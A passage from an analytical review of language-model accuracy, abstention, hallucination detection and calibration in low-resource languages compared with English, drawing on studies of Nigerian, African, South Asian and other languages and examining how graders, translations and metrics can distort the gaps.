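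Afolabi and colleagues also repeated the Nigerian questions in the four languages but asked for the answers in English. If the models knew the answers but could not express them in these languages, accuracy should have risen. It rose by 1.9 points in Yorùbá and 0.5 in Pidgin, and fell slightly in Hausa and Igbo. They conclude that the models do not know these facts. But the models still had to understand the questions in these languages, so the test rules out only difficulty expressing the answers. The test would also have been more informative on the British and American questions, where the models demonstrably knew many more of the answers.

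A model may have learned a fact even if it answers wrongly in English. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) separates facts that a model has not stored from facts that it has stored but cannot recall. In its tests, frontier models failed to recall 26% to 34% of the facts when they answered directly, and 11% to 12% when they reasoned first. Recall failures accounted for more than 70% of the errors made by OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Models could therefore have stored some of the Nigerian figures but be unable to recall them in any language. However, Afolabi and colleagues suspect that most of the figures were barely present in the training text, because they appear in tables inside PDF reports.

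Accuracy varies widely with the kind of fact. When Afolabi and colleagues asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 about all 54 African countries in English, it got 96% of questions about culture and 98% of those about politics right, but only 26% of those about statistics. They contrast their results with Afri-MCQA, a test of everyday African culture in which language was a bigger obstacle than missing knowledge. If a model answers questions about a subject accurately in English, most of its errors on that subject in Hausa will be due to the language.

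### Current models

Models varied widely around the averages above. On the British and American questions, Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored between 6 points lower and 3 points higher in the Nigerian languages than in English. Qwen3 and Mistral Large 3 lost roughly two thirds of what they could answer in English. Two 8-billion-parameter models adapted to African languages did no better. One of them, N-ATLaS, got 6% of the Nigerian questions right in Igbo and 12% in Hausa, even though it had as much training data in Igbo as in Hausa and its developers rated its Igbo writing above its Yorùbá.

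GPT-5.6 scored 28% in English, 31% in Igbo and 22% in Yorùbá on the Nigerian statistics. With 100 questions per language, the margin of error on each score is about 9 points, so the higher Igbo score is weak evidence that the model does better in Igbo. Also, 81 of the 100 answers come from a single survey report.

Anthropic first reported the accuracy gap between English and low-resource languages in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A system card describes a developer's tests of a new model. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* now gives results by language for four newer models on Global-MMLU. The table shows each model's score in four other languages as a percentage of its English score.

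| Model | Hindi | Bengali | Swahili | Yorùbá |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.4 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 98.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.2 | 98.6 | 98.3 | 96.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98.5 | 97.2 | 96.9 | 93.6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 96.6 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 87.0 |

By the same measure, LLaMA 70B kept only 79% to 86% of its English score in Bengali when Datta and colleagues tested it. The comparison is loose, because the Claude models could reason at length before answering and Datta and colleagues used only part of the question set. Even so, the strongest models have nearly closed the gap with English on this test, but the cheaper ones have not.

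Relative scores can make a difference in errors look small. If Haiku 5.5 scored 90% in English, it would score 78.3% in Yorùbá, and its share of wrong answers would more than double, from 10% to 21.7%.

Averages over many languages are even less informative about the weakest ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports 94.0% accuracy on Global-MMLU across 42 languages and 93.0% on MILU, a test with questions about Indian culture in ten Indian languages and English. It does not break down either figure by language.

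A multiple-choice test also requires very little writing in the language. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) had models translate texts through a series of languages and back, and rated the quality of the result. The best model, Gemini-3-Flash, scored 91.0 on well-resourced languages and 75.4 on African and South American ones, where the next-best model scored 43.7. A model that picks the right option in Yorùbá could therefore still be unable to explain it properly in that language.

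### Health questions

In an early audit, *Better to Ask in English* (2024), Jin, Chandra and colleagues asked two now-obsolete models, ChatGPT-3.5 and the open medical model MedAlpaca, health questions in English, Spanish, Chinese and Hindi. The non-English answers were correct less often and were less consistent across repeated attempts.

*Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026) uses questions closer to those that people actually ask. The 5,609 questions came from 101 community health workers in Rwanda, who described cases in Kinyarwanda. Experts rated answers by five models and by local doctors and nurses on 11 criteria, each from 1 to 5. In English, Gemini-2 averaged 4.56 and GPT-4o averaged 4.53.

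Four of the five models scored an average of 0.15 points lower in Kinyarwanda than in English but still outscored the clinicians. The fifth, a medical model called Meditron-70B, averaged 3.99 in English but produced unusable text in Kinyarwanda, a failure that is at least obvious to the health worker.

The small drop for the other four is encouraging, but the experts rated answers to 401 questions in English and to a different 105 in Kinyarwanda. The researchers drew all the questions at random from the same collection, so the two sets should be similar in difficulty, but the comparison cannot show whether a model answered the same question safely in English and dangerously in Kinyarwanda. An average over 11 criteria, including local context and the absence of irrelevant content, could also hide an occasional wrong dose. The experts also seemed to like the longer, more structured style of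 the models' answers, which would raise the models' scores in either language.

### When a model declines to answer

Most of these scores measure accuracy, and a model can lose accuracy without stating anything false. For example, in its system card for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, OpenAI reported that the earlier GPT-3.5 Turbo got 6.1% right on a Hausa version of ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. GPT-4o got 71.4%. Most of these questions have four options, so blind guessing would have scored about 25%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo must often have failed to give a usable choice.

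Suppose a model answers the same 100 questions in English and in a low-resource language, and may decline.

| | English | Low-resource language |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 70 | 40 |
| Wrong answers | 20 | 20 |
| Declined | 10 | 40 |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 20% | 20% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions attempted | 22% | 33% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 67% | 33% |
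| Wrong or declined, as a share of all questions | 30% | 60% |

The model makes the same number of false statements in both languages, but an answer in the low-resource language has a one-in-three chance of being false, compared with about one in five in English. When the model did not produce the right answer, however, it declined to answer more often in the low-resource language. The last row counts declining as an error, as Datta and colleagues and Afolabi and colleagues both do, and this doubles the apparent failure rate. Both groups told the models to give only the answer, so refusals were probably rare, but neither reports them separately.

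The choice of denominator changes rankings of real models too. On AA-Omniscience, a factual test without web access, Claude Fable 5 ranked first for accuracy but 15th for how rarely it gave a wrong answer instead of declining, according to the newsletter article *Behold Mythos!*. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 gives only overall figures for right, wrong and declined answers on the same test. Figures for each language would supply much of the evidence that the field lacks.

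### Using other languages to decide when to decline

*Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2024) examined whether methods that help models decline to answer in English also work in other languages. It used translated exam questions and a test of everyday common sense, with about 800 questions per language in each. The seven low-resource languages were all South Asian: Bengali, Tamil, Nepali, Malayalam, Marathi, Telugu and Kannada.

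The study measured abstain accuracy, the share of questions that the model either answers correctly or declines when its answer would have been wrong. The existing methods included thresholds on token probabilities, requests for a confidence rating, extra training, and checks on whether repeated answers agree. With Aya-13B, a multilingual model, abstain accuracy was 8.4 percentage points lower on average in the low-resource languages than in eight high-resource ones, and the largest drop was 20.5 points.

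Asking the model for a confidence rating was one of the methods that failed badly. Its abstain accuracy on the exam questions fell from 61.3% to 48.6%, because in the low-resource languages Aya-13B gave the same rating, such as 0.8, to almost every answer, which left a threshold nothing to sort. (Classifiers that read a model's internal activations lost much less in the tests by Datta and colleagues.)

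Feng and colleagues proposed a method in which the model first answers the question, then writes three paragraphs of feedback on its answer, each in a different language related to that of the question. They chose these languages by similarity in features such as grammar, sounds, ancestry and geography. Finally, the model reads the feedback, judges whether the answer is true, and declines to answer if it judges it false. To test whether related languages matter, they also tried feedback in the question's own language, in English and in random languages. The table gives abstain accuracy averaged over the seven low-resource languages.

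| Language of feedback | Aya-13B, exam | GPT-4, exam | Aya-13B, common sense | GPT-4, common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the question | 55.1% | 61.3% | 50.1% | 47.8% |
| English | 59.9% | 61.7% | 52.7% | 42.1% |
| Random languages | 58.3% | 63.1% | 55.1% | 45.7% |
| Related languages | 63.5% | 67.8% | 57.7% | 59.2% |

Related languages did best in every column. One reason may be that feedback in related languages conflicted most often, and the model made its best decisions when feedback conflicted.

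Feng and colleagues report improvements of up to 9.2% over existing methods in low-resource languages. The 9.2% is a relative gain, so it can't be compared directly with the drop of 8.4 points or taken to show that the method reverses it. It comes from GPT-4 on the exam questions, where abstain accuracy rose 5.7 points, from 62.1% with the best existing method to 67.8%. The average relative gain over the best existing method was 4.9%. GPT-4 still did almost 11 points better in the high-resource languages on the same questions, although Aya-13B had no such gap.

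A model can score well on abstain accuracy and still be useless. If it gets only 35% of questions right, it could score 65% by declining every one. Feng and colleagues report two further measures partly for this reason, but a high abstain accuracy in a language that a model handles badly deserves some suspicion.

Two later methods build on the idea. *MKA* (2025) translates the question itself into related languages, has the model answer each version, and uses the agreement between the answers to decide whether to respond. If MKA were applied to the Irion County question, the answers "Mertzon", "Albemarle" and "Harbor Beach" would not match, and the model could decline to respond. *CausalAbstain* (2025) addresses the risk that feedback in a poorly learned language is wrong. It compares the influence of each piece of feedback on the decision with that of the question alone, ignores feedback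 whose influence is no greater, and takes a vote across languages. Both methods need at least one language to reveal an error that the others miss, so they offer little protection when a model gives the same false answer in every language.

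## Errors in the detectors, judges and translated tests

Many of the programs that grade answers or flag false text are themselves language models. Like the models they check, they have less training text in some languages and tend to make more mistakes in those languages. These mistakes can create a false gap between languages in the measured results or hide a real one.

Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly in both English and Bengali. The grader accepts no wrong answers, but it rejects 3% of right answers in English and 12% in Bengali, perhaps because it doesn't recognise alternative spellings. Measured accuracy is then 67.9% in English (97% of 70%) and 61.6% in Bengali (88% of 70%). The grader's errors alone make the model appear 6.3 points worse in Bengali.

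Accepting wrong answers has the opposite effect. If $a$ is the true accuracy, $r$ the share of right answers that the grader rejects and $w$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts, then

$$\text{measured accuracy} = a(1-r) + (1-a)w$$

If the grader also accepted 28% of wrong answers in Bengali, measured accuracy there would return to 70%, even though the grader would misjudge one answer in six.

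Graders that reject correct answers distort measured error rates most when models are accurate. If true accuracy were 95% in both languages, the same grader would mark as wrong 7.9% of English answers and 16.4% of Bengali answers, making the Bengali error rate look about twice as high. As models improve, grading errors can therefore account for more of the remaining gap between languages.

Few studies measure both $r$ and $w$, but researchers who know them for each language can solve the equation for $a$, much as ul Islam and colleagues corrected their detector's counts in the 30-language study.

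### Detectors that miss errors and detectors that flag too many

In *Multi-Hall-SA*, Ralethe and Buys (2026) tested how well models spot false statements in English and four official South African languages. They took statements from the government's services website and had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet change one detail, such as a date, a place or a department's name, in the same way in each language. Four open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters then judged 3,500 statements per language, half of them false, without looking anything up. The table gives their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one percentage.

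| Model | English | isiXhosa | isiZulu | Sesotho | Sepedi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 86.4 | 78.1 | 75.1 | 73.2 | 71.3 |
| Aya-101 | 78.2 | 73.2 | 70.3 | 69.1 | 67.2 |
| T0++ | 76.2 | 68.2 | 64.4 | 62.3 | 59.1 |
| Llama 3.1 | 72.3 | 59.2 | 55.4 | 53.4 | 51.2 |

A program that flagged every statement as false would score 66.7, because it would catch all the false ones and half of its flags would be correct. Llama 3.1 scored lower in all four South African languages.

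The models mostly failed by letting false statements through. On average, they flagged a statement in English but passed its translation in 14.6% of cases, while the reverse happened in 4.7%. Detectors like these would make hallucination rates in a low-resource language look lower than they are. If a detector caught 75% of errors in English and 50% in Sepedi, and raised no false alarms, it would measure rates of 15% in English and 10% in Sepedi when the true rate in both was 20%.

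(The paper's abstract says that models detect up to 23.6% fewer hallucinations in the South African languages. That number matches the relative fall in Llama 3.1's F1 score, from 72% to 55%, which is not the same as a share of hallucinations missed.)

When Ralethe and Buys gave the models up to five relevant facts with each statement, the average gap in F1 between English and the other languages fell from about 13 points to 6. Much of the failure therefore came from a lack of accessible knowledge rather than an inability to read the statement. The facts came from a database that covered most of the organisations and places mentioned, so a real search system would probably help less.

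Detectors that compare an answer with a source text may instead overstate hallucination rates. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, which found the highest rates in Icelandic, notes that its detectors may raise more false alarms in lower-resource languages, where their training data is noisier. A model that judges a claim from memory may accept whatever it cannot contradict. If so, the Icelandic rates are biased upward and the South African ones downward. Knowing that a detector is less accurate in a language is therefore not enough to correct its figures, because its errors could push them either way.

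The choice of detector can also matter more than the language. In the same benchmark, a detector built on EuroBERT labelled 88% of test tokens correctly in Danish but only 68% in German, which has far more text available. A detector built on mmBERT labelled about 90% correctly in both languages.

*When Models Lie, We Learn* (Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues, 2025) provides a wider comparison. Its dataset, PsiloQA, contains 24 models' answers to factual questions in 14 languages. GPT-4o compared each answer with a Wikipedia passage and marked the false parts. A version of mmBERT trained on these labels was the best detector overall. Rykov and colleagues also tested it on Mu-SHROOM, a smaller set of about 100 to 150 answers per language in which people had marked the errors. The table shows the overlap between the detector's output and the answer key for seven of the languages. Overlap is the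 number of characters marked false in both, as a percentage of those marked false in either.

| Answer key | Farsi | English | Chinese | Hindi | German | Basque | Czech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (PsiloQA) | 77 | 71 | 62 | 61 | 55 | 50 | 49 |
| People (Mu-SHROOM) | 69 | 58 | 38 | 72 | 64 | 48 | 42 |

The detector was weak in Basque and Czech on both sets, but it did better in Farsi than in English on both, and its lowest score on the human labels was in Chinese, out of seven languages. Detection therefore does not simply get worse as text gets scarcer. The human labels deserve more weight than GPT-4o's labels in PsiloQA, because Rykov and colleagues checked the latter by hand for only 100 answers, all in English. In the other languages, a high score on PsiloQA shows only that the detector agrees with GPT-4o, which may be wrong.

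In *Halluverse-M3*, Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues (2026) showed 14 models a correct text and a version with one error, in four languages, and asked whether the error was a wrong name, a wrong relationship or an invented statement. All 14 did best in English, followed by Arabic, Turkish and Hindi. The top model, GPT-4o, scored 88.6% in English and 81.2% in Hindi on answers to questions, and 80.2% and 71.6% on summaries of conversations. Invented statements were the hardest to classify, and GPT-4o recognised only 60% of them in Hindi summaries.

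This is easier than finding hallucinations in practice, because the models were given the correct text and could assume that the other contained an error. The scores therefore don't measure misses or false alarms, so they can't show whether a model would overcount or undercount hallucinations in Hindi. GPT-4o also had an advantage because it had written the errors. Some of the Hindi deficit may come from the answer key, since human annotators agreed less often in Hindi than in English.

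*Poly-FEVER* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), an older dataset, tested how well models recognise false claims in languages with still less text, including Amharic and Georgian. ChatGPT and several Llama models labelled about 78,000 English claims, translated into ten languages, as true or false. The paper linked differences in performance to a claim's topic and to how much web material there was about it. The models are now obsolete, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

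### Words split into more tokens

*Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (Arabov and Khaybullina, 2026) measures how finely tokenizers split words in Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken in Russia. Mistral 7B's tokenizer uses 1.3 tokens per word in English, 3.8 in Turkish and 4.8 in Bashkir. GPT-2's uses 1.4, 3.6 and 7.8. Turkish and Bashkir both build long words by adding suffixes, so word structure alone cannot explain why Bashkir needs more tokens than Turkish.

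*A multilingual hallucination benchmark* suggests that finer splitting inflates hallucination rates, since more tokens give a detector more opportunities to flag something. As noted earlier, though, extra tokens change a per-token rate only if they are spread unevenly between true and false words. Take a sentence of 20 words, one of them wrong:

| Case | Tokens per correct word | Tokens in the wrong word | Hallucination rate per token |
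|---|---|---|---|
| English, wrong name | 1 | 2 | 9.5% |
| Low-resource language, name split in proportion | 4 | 8 | 9.5% |
| Low-resource language, name split more finely | 4 | 12 | 13.6% |
| Low-resource language, wrong year written in digits | 4 | 2 | 2.6% |

A wrong name can therefore push the per-token rate up and a wrong year can push it down, although each sentence contains one error.

The argument about extra opportunities applies better to the share of answers with at least one flagged token. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of correct tokens at random, it would flag 19% of error-free answers with 21 tokens but 57% of those with 84, even if both said the same thing. Real false alarms tend to cluster, which would make the difference smaller. Counting claims avoids the problem, and counting characters, as Rykov and colleagues do, at least removes the tokenizer from the calculation.

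### Language models as judges

Researchers also ask language models to grade whole answers or rate how well they are written. Arabov and Khaybullina compared three such judges, open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, with three native speakers of Bashkir. The comparison covered 100 texts by six models, which both groups rated from 1 to 5 for grammar, coherence and correctness of the language.

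The judges' ratings correlated only weakly with the native speakers' ratings. The rank correlation, which is 1 if two sets of ratings put the texts in the same order and 0 if they are unrelated, was 0.46 for grammar and 0.33 for coherence. For correctness of the language it was 0.16, which could be due to chance (p = 0.11). The speakers agreed fairly well among themselves on all three criteria, so differences in taste do not fully explain the low correlations. The table gives average ratings for four of the six models.

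| Model that wrote the texts | Grammar, judges | Grammar, speakers | Language, judges | Language, speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YandexGPT-5-Lite | 2.89 | 2.94 | 2.56 | 3.82 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.83 | 2.12 | 2.58 | 3.24 |
| GPT-2 base | 2.37 | 1.39 | 2.66 | 2.33 |
| GPT-2 medium | 2.13 | 1.16 | 2.16 | 1.70 |

The judges gave middling marks to nearly everything. They rated the language of GPT-2 base above that of YandexGPT, but the speakers rated YandexGPT far higher. The judges also gave GPT-2 medium 2.16 for language, although almost three quarters of the tokens it produced were not Bashkir.

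A study that relied on these judges would understate the difference between good and broken Bashkir. If it compared languages, it might conclude that models stay reasonably fluent in Bashkir when native speakers would say that several do not. This comparison did not test fact-checking, so it does not show how well the judges would count hallucinations. But a judge whose scores barely depend on whether a text is in Bashkir is unlikely to assess the text's content reliably. Larger judges may do much better, and repeating the comparison with a current commercial model would be cheap.

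### Who translated the questions

Translation can change how hard a question is, even though parallel items are meant to be equally difficult. Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* with 25 models that developers had adapted to choose between fixed options. The models answered 100 items from Belebele, a reading comprehension test, and 100 from XNLI, a test of judging whether one sentence follows from another. They answered each item in three forms: the English original, an existing human translation, and a new translation by a language model. The table gives average accuracy for some of the languages.

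| Test and language | English | Human translation | Model translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele, Tamil | 98.8% | 83.5% | 92.6% |
| Belebele, Hindi | 98.8% | 90.2% | 97.6% |
| Belebele, Swahili | 98.8% | 95.0% | 98.1% |
| Belebele, German | 98.8% | 98.8% | 99.0% |
| XNLI, Vietnamese | 91.2% | 76.8% | 86.2% |
| XNLI, Arabic | 91.2% | 78.2% | 87.9% |
| XNLI, Swahili | 91.2% | 80.0% | 84.4% |

Accuracy was higher on the model's translation in all 23 combinations of test and language, and the difference was statistically significant in 12. On Belebele, the model's translation narrowed Tamil's accuracy gap with English from 15.3 points to 6.2. The 23 results are not independent, because every language used the same 100 items from each test. A different translator might also give different results. Still, the nine-point change in Tamil is larger than many of the gaps between languages that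 studies report.

Du and colleagues think that model translations stay close to the English wording, which makes them easier for models trained mostly on English. They conclude that tests translated by language models understate the gap. Alternatively, some human translations may contain mistakes or awkward phrasing that make a question hard for anyone, in which case the human version exaggerates the gap. Du and colleagues did find faulty items in existing tests and removed 237 misaligned exam questions before they began. Both explanations could be partly right. Model scores alone cannot separate them, but testing Tamil speakers on both versions could. If the speakers scored about 98% on the human translation, the 15-point deficit would reflect the models' weakness rather than faults in the translation.

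Machine translation does not always make a test easier. Across the whole study, accuracy was 4.1 points lower than in English on human translations, 0.6 points lower on the new model translations, and 5.3 points lower on machine translations supplied by the tests' original developers. These groups contain different tasks and languages, so comparing their averages gives only weak evidence. Poor translations may garble some questions, and good ones that follow the English closely may simplify others.

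Mixing human and machine translations can also distort comparisons between low-resource languages. On questions about harmful or toxic text, the models lost 15 points in Swahili but only 5 in Tamil. Du and colleagues attribute this difference to the translation method, since people translated these questions into Swahili and a language model translated them into Tamil. A reader who didn't know this would conclude that the models handled such text much better in Tamil, although Tamil had the larger loss overall.

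Checks on translation quality often depend on models as well. Zhang and colleagues used Google's translation service for Poly-FEVER after bilingual members of the team compared samples from several systems. A GPT-based program then scored 5% of the translations. Such a program might well miss a subtle change of meaning in Amharic, and a single changed word can make a true claim false while its label remains "true". A model that judged the translated claim correctly would then be marked wrong. Abdaljalil and colleagues also used Google's service, but native speakers reviewed every item and discarded bad ones.

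### What a trustworthy measurement needs

Speakers of the language should first write the test questions, or translate them and then take the test themselves, so that researchers know what score a competent reader would get. Researchers should remove questions that speakers cannot answer from the text. If a study uses several translators or translation programs, it should report results for each.

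People also need to check the automatic marks in every language, including English, on ordinary answers from the models under study. Errors planted by another model are easier to produce but may not resemble real ones. The checkers should read answers the program accepted as well as those it rejected, because the hallucinations it missed are among the accepted ones. The study can then report, for each language, how often the program misses hallucinations and how often it rejects sound answers, and correct its figures.

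The samples have to be larger than usual. If a grader rejects 12% of right answers in Bengali, a check of 50 right answers would have a margin of error of about 9 points either way, which is wider than the 6.3-point gap in the example at the start of this section. A check of 400 would reduce the margin to about 3 points. If the model is right 70% of the time, finding 400 right answers means reading about 600. Having two people spend three minutes each on every answer would cost about $1,500 per language, at the $25 an hour that Rykov and colleagues cite for annotators of an English dataset. GPT-4o labelled all of PsiloQA, some 70,000 answers, for an estimated $535, which explains why so many researchers choose automatic labels. For one language, though, the human check is affordable if enough qualified readers can be found.

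The Rwandan health study described earlier comes close to this standard, but its experts did not rate answers to the same questions in both languages.

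## Calibration of the probabilities models assign

A grader that rejects correct Bengali answers lowers measured accuracy, so the model looks overconfident in Bengali. Multiple-choice questions reduce this problem, and most studies of calibration across languages use them.

In *On the Calibration of Massively Multilingual Language Models* (2022), Ahuja, Sitaram and colleagues trained two early multilingual models on English examples of four tasks and tested them in other languages. On XNLI, the sentence-inference test, one of the models, XLM-R, had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 7.3% in English, 13.3% on average in the other languages and 19.1% in Swahili. In *On the Calibration of Multilingual Question Answering LLMs* (2023), Yang, Dan and colleagues tested five models on questions about a passage. Average ECE rose from 7.3% in English to about 18% across 11 other languages, while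 the share of exactly right answers fell from 68% to 44%.

In both studies, ECE tended to be higher in languages with less training text. But for all five of Yang and colleagues' models, ECE correlated more strongly with a language's grammatical distance from English (0.56 to 0.77) than with the amount of training text (−0.31 to −0.72). These models had learned their tasks mainly or only from English examples, which could by itself make their confidence less reliable in other languages.

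### Eight model families

Zhou and colleagues tested newer models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, from eight model families. They used 1,000 exam questions in each of 15 languages and 400 reading-comprehension questions in each of 122 language varieties, all translated by people. The table shows their results on the exam questions.

| Model | ECE, English | ECE, other languages | AUROC, English | AUROC, other languages |
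|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 | 4.6% | 23.1% | 80% | 64% |
| DeepSeek | 9.1% | 26.2% | 66% | 57% |
| Qwen3 | 12.1% | 13.7% | 82% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5 | 15.8% | 21.2% | 78% | 70% |
| Phi | 20.5% | 27.1% | 71% | 57% |
| Aya | 20.7% | 26.8% | 75% | 68% |
| Mistral | 23.9% | 34.2% | 74% | 64% |
| Olmo 3 | 28.7% | 27.2% | 65% | 56% |

Seven of the eight models had a lower ECE in English. The exception, Olmo 3, was badly calibrated in English too. All eight had an AUROC 6 to 16 points higher in English.

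Qwen3 had almost the same ECE in English as in other languages, while Qwen2.5 had a wider gap. Qwen3's training data contained 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages, compared with 18 trillion in 29 languages for Qwen2.5. Broader training data may improve calibration, although the two models differ in other ways.

The size of the ECE gaps is doubtful, because some of the published values are too high to be averages weighted by group size. Mistral got only one of 1,000 Bengali questions right and had a Brier score of 0.117. When nearly every answer is wrong, the Brier score is almost equal to the average squared confidence, so average confidence, and therefore ECE, could be at most about 34%, the square root of 0.117, but the published ECE is 49.7%.

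An unweighted average would explain this. If ten groups with confidences of about 5%, 15% and so on up to 95% contained no right answers and all counted equally, the result would be 50%. The calculation apparently gave a group of three answers as much weight as a group of 300. A correctly weighted ECE cannot exceed the square root of the Brier score, but nine other values from the exam questions do.

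Equal weighting probably inflated LLaMA 3's ECE outside English. About 79% of its correct answers there had confidence below 50%, so the high-confidence groups contained few answers and their accuracy was mostly noise. Its average confidence was only about 7 points below its accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with an ECE of 23.1%. The reading-comprehension results do not show this discrepancy, and on those questions LLaMA 3's ECE was 4.0% in English and averaged 10.9% across all the languages. Its calibration was clearly worse outside English, but probably not five times worse.

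Measured calibration also depends on how the probabilities are read. When Zhou and colleagues let LLaMA 3 write its answer and used the probability of the letter it wrote as its confidence, its ECE was 6.7% in English and 12.2% in other languages. Its AUROC outside English was 49.6%, no better than chance, but its accuracy was only 27%, so it had little knowledge for its confidence to reflect.

Model size alone made little difference. LLaMA with 70 billion parameters had an average AUROC of 65% across the 15 languages, compared with 64% for the 8-billion-parameter version.

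### Low calibration error from guessing

LLaMA 3's accuracy in Yorùbá was close to chance, yet its expected calibration error there (8.2%) was lower than in any other language except English. Its confidence in Yorùbá averaged 31.5% when it was right and 28.7% when it was wrong. In English the averages were 68.0% and 44.2%. A user who ignored every answer with less than 50% confidence would discard 26% of the right answers in English and 94% in Yorùbá.

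The reading-comprehension test has many more cases like this. The table shows LLaMA 3's results in six of its languages.

| Language | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 87.8% | 4.0% | 88% | 0.081 |
| German | 86.8% | 13.4% | 72% | 0.129 |
| Luganda | 35.5% | 2.5% | 58% | 0.225 |
| Lao | 32.5% | 2.1% | 60% | 0.215 |
| Oromo | 31.8% | 2.4% | 53% | 0.217 |
| Armenian | 0.2% | 63.8% | 2% | 0.421 |

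LLaMA 3 would look more trustworthy in Lao than in English if judged by ECE alone. It got most Lao questions wrong, but its confidence was suitably low.

The Armenian result is a different kind of failure. Random guessing would give 25% accuracy, so a model with 0.2% accuracy was evidently not choosing among the four letters, yet it had about 64% confidence in whatever it produced instead. Burmese, Georgian and Khmer show the same pattern. Software that expects one of four letters would catch these errors, so they are less dangerous than the ECE suggests. Zhou and colleagues advise against interpreting calibration scores where accuracy is at or below chance.

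They also report that calibration correlates with the amount of text in a language. Among the reading-comprehension languages, those with a larger share of Common Crawl tended to have lower (better) Brier scores (rank correlation −0.59) and higher AUROC (0.66). They give no correlation for ECE.

The Brier result is weak evidence about calibration, because the score also depends on accuracy. A model that gave the same, perfectly calibrated confidence to every answer would score 0.11 if it were right 87% of the time and 0.22 if it were right 33% of the time. The AUROC result is more informative, and shows that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones less well in languages with little text. This is partly because models guess more in those languages, and no confidence score can separate lucky guesses from unlucky ones.

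### Underconfident LLaMA 3, overconfident Aya

Researchers usually describe miscalibrated language models as overconfident. LLaMA 3 was underconfident in most languages on the exam questions, as the table shows.

| Language | Accuracy | Average confidence | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61.2% | 58.8% | −2.4 points |
| Japanese | 43.0% | 24.0% | −19.0 points |
| Korean | 42.5% | 31.2% | −11.3 points |
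| German | 44.4% | 33.8% | −10.6 points |
| Hindi | 39.9% | 31.7% | −8.2 points |
| Swahili | 32.2% | 31.5% | −0.7 points |
| Bengali | 35.2% | 34.6% | −0.6 points |
| Yorùbá | 27.4% | 29.4% | +2.0 points |

The underconfidence averaged about 9 points in the eight languages other than English that Zhou and colleagues class as high-resource, but only 4 points in the six they class as low-resource. In Bengali, Swahili and Yorùbá, average confidence was close to accuracy because both were low.

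Compared with English, though, LLaMA 3's confidence fell slightly less than its accuracy in those three languages. In Yorùbá, its accuracy was 33.8 points lower than in English and its confidence was 29.4 points lower. It was nearly calibrated in Yorùbá, but somewhat more confident relative to its accuracy than in English.

Some of the underconfidence may reflect uncertainty about how to format the reply, for example whether to begin with a letter or a Japanese word, rather than uncertainty about the answer. If the probabilities of the four answer letters added up to 100%, the highest would be at least 25%, but LLaMA 3's average confidence was 24.0% in Japanese and 23.2% in Chinese, so some probability must have gone to other tokens. Rescaling the four probabilities to add up to 100% would raise the model's confidence in Japanese and reduce the 19-point gap.

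Aya, a model designed for many languages, was overconfident in all of them, including English. Its average confidence on the exam questions was about 77%, while its accuracy was about 49%. On reading comprehension, the figures were about 83% and 68%.

The difference between the two models is clearest in Swahili. LLaMA 3 answered 32.2% of the Swahili exam questions correctly and Aya 31.3%, but their Brier scores, where lower is better, were 0.215 and 0.367. Giving every answer a confidence of 25% would have scored about 0.22, much better than Aya's own confidence estimates.

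Zhou and colleagues attribute the contrast to the models' training. LLaMA 3's developers concentrated the later stages on English, while Aya's aimed for broad coverage of languages and paid less attention to calibration. This is plausible, but two models that differ in many other ways cannot confirm it. (Probabilities from an earlier layer of the models were usually better calibrated outside English.)

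### Confidence in written answers

Because chatbots usually answer users in sentences rather than with a multiple-choice letter, Zhou and colleagues also had LLaMA 3 solve 250 maths problems in each of eight languages, writing out its reasoning. They measured its confidence as the geometric mean of its token probabilities. The table gives the results for four of the languages. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are so large that the model was probably overconfident at every level of confidence. If so, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE.

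| Language | Accuracy | ECE | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 65.6% | 18.9% | 84.5% |
| German | 51.6% | 32.5% | 84.1% |
| Thai | 36.4% | 48.4% | 84.8% |
| Bengali | 14.0% | 73.3% | 87.3% |

Accuracy was more than 50 points lower in Bengali than in English, but confidence was no lower. The model was extremely overconfident here, although it had been underconfident or nearly calibrated on exam questions.

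The most likely reason is that the average covers every token in a worked solution. Most of those tokens are routine wording, which the model can predict easily even when it is about to make an arithmetic mistake. Splitting Bengali words into many tokens may push the average up further, because the last pieces of a word are easy to predict from the first.

Short factual answers followed the same pattern. Across seven languages, the implied average confidence stayed between 64% and 69%, while accuracy ranged from 52% in English to 18% in Japanese. Japanese has plenty of text online, so scarcity does not explain that result well. The automatic marking may also have rejected correct Japanese answers written in a different form. The maths problems are more reliable evidence because their answers are numbers.

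P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being correct, gave a very different result on the maths problems, with an ECE of 11.0% in English and 12.2% in Bengali. Average confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the ECE, so it must have been at least 54% in English and at most 27% in Bengali.

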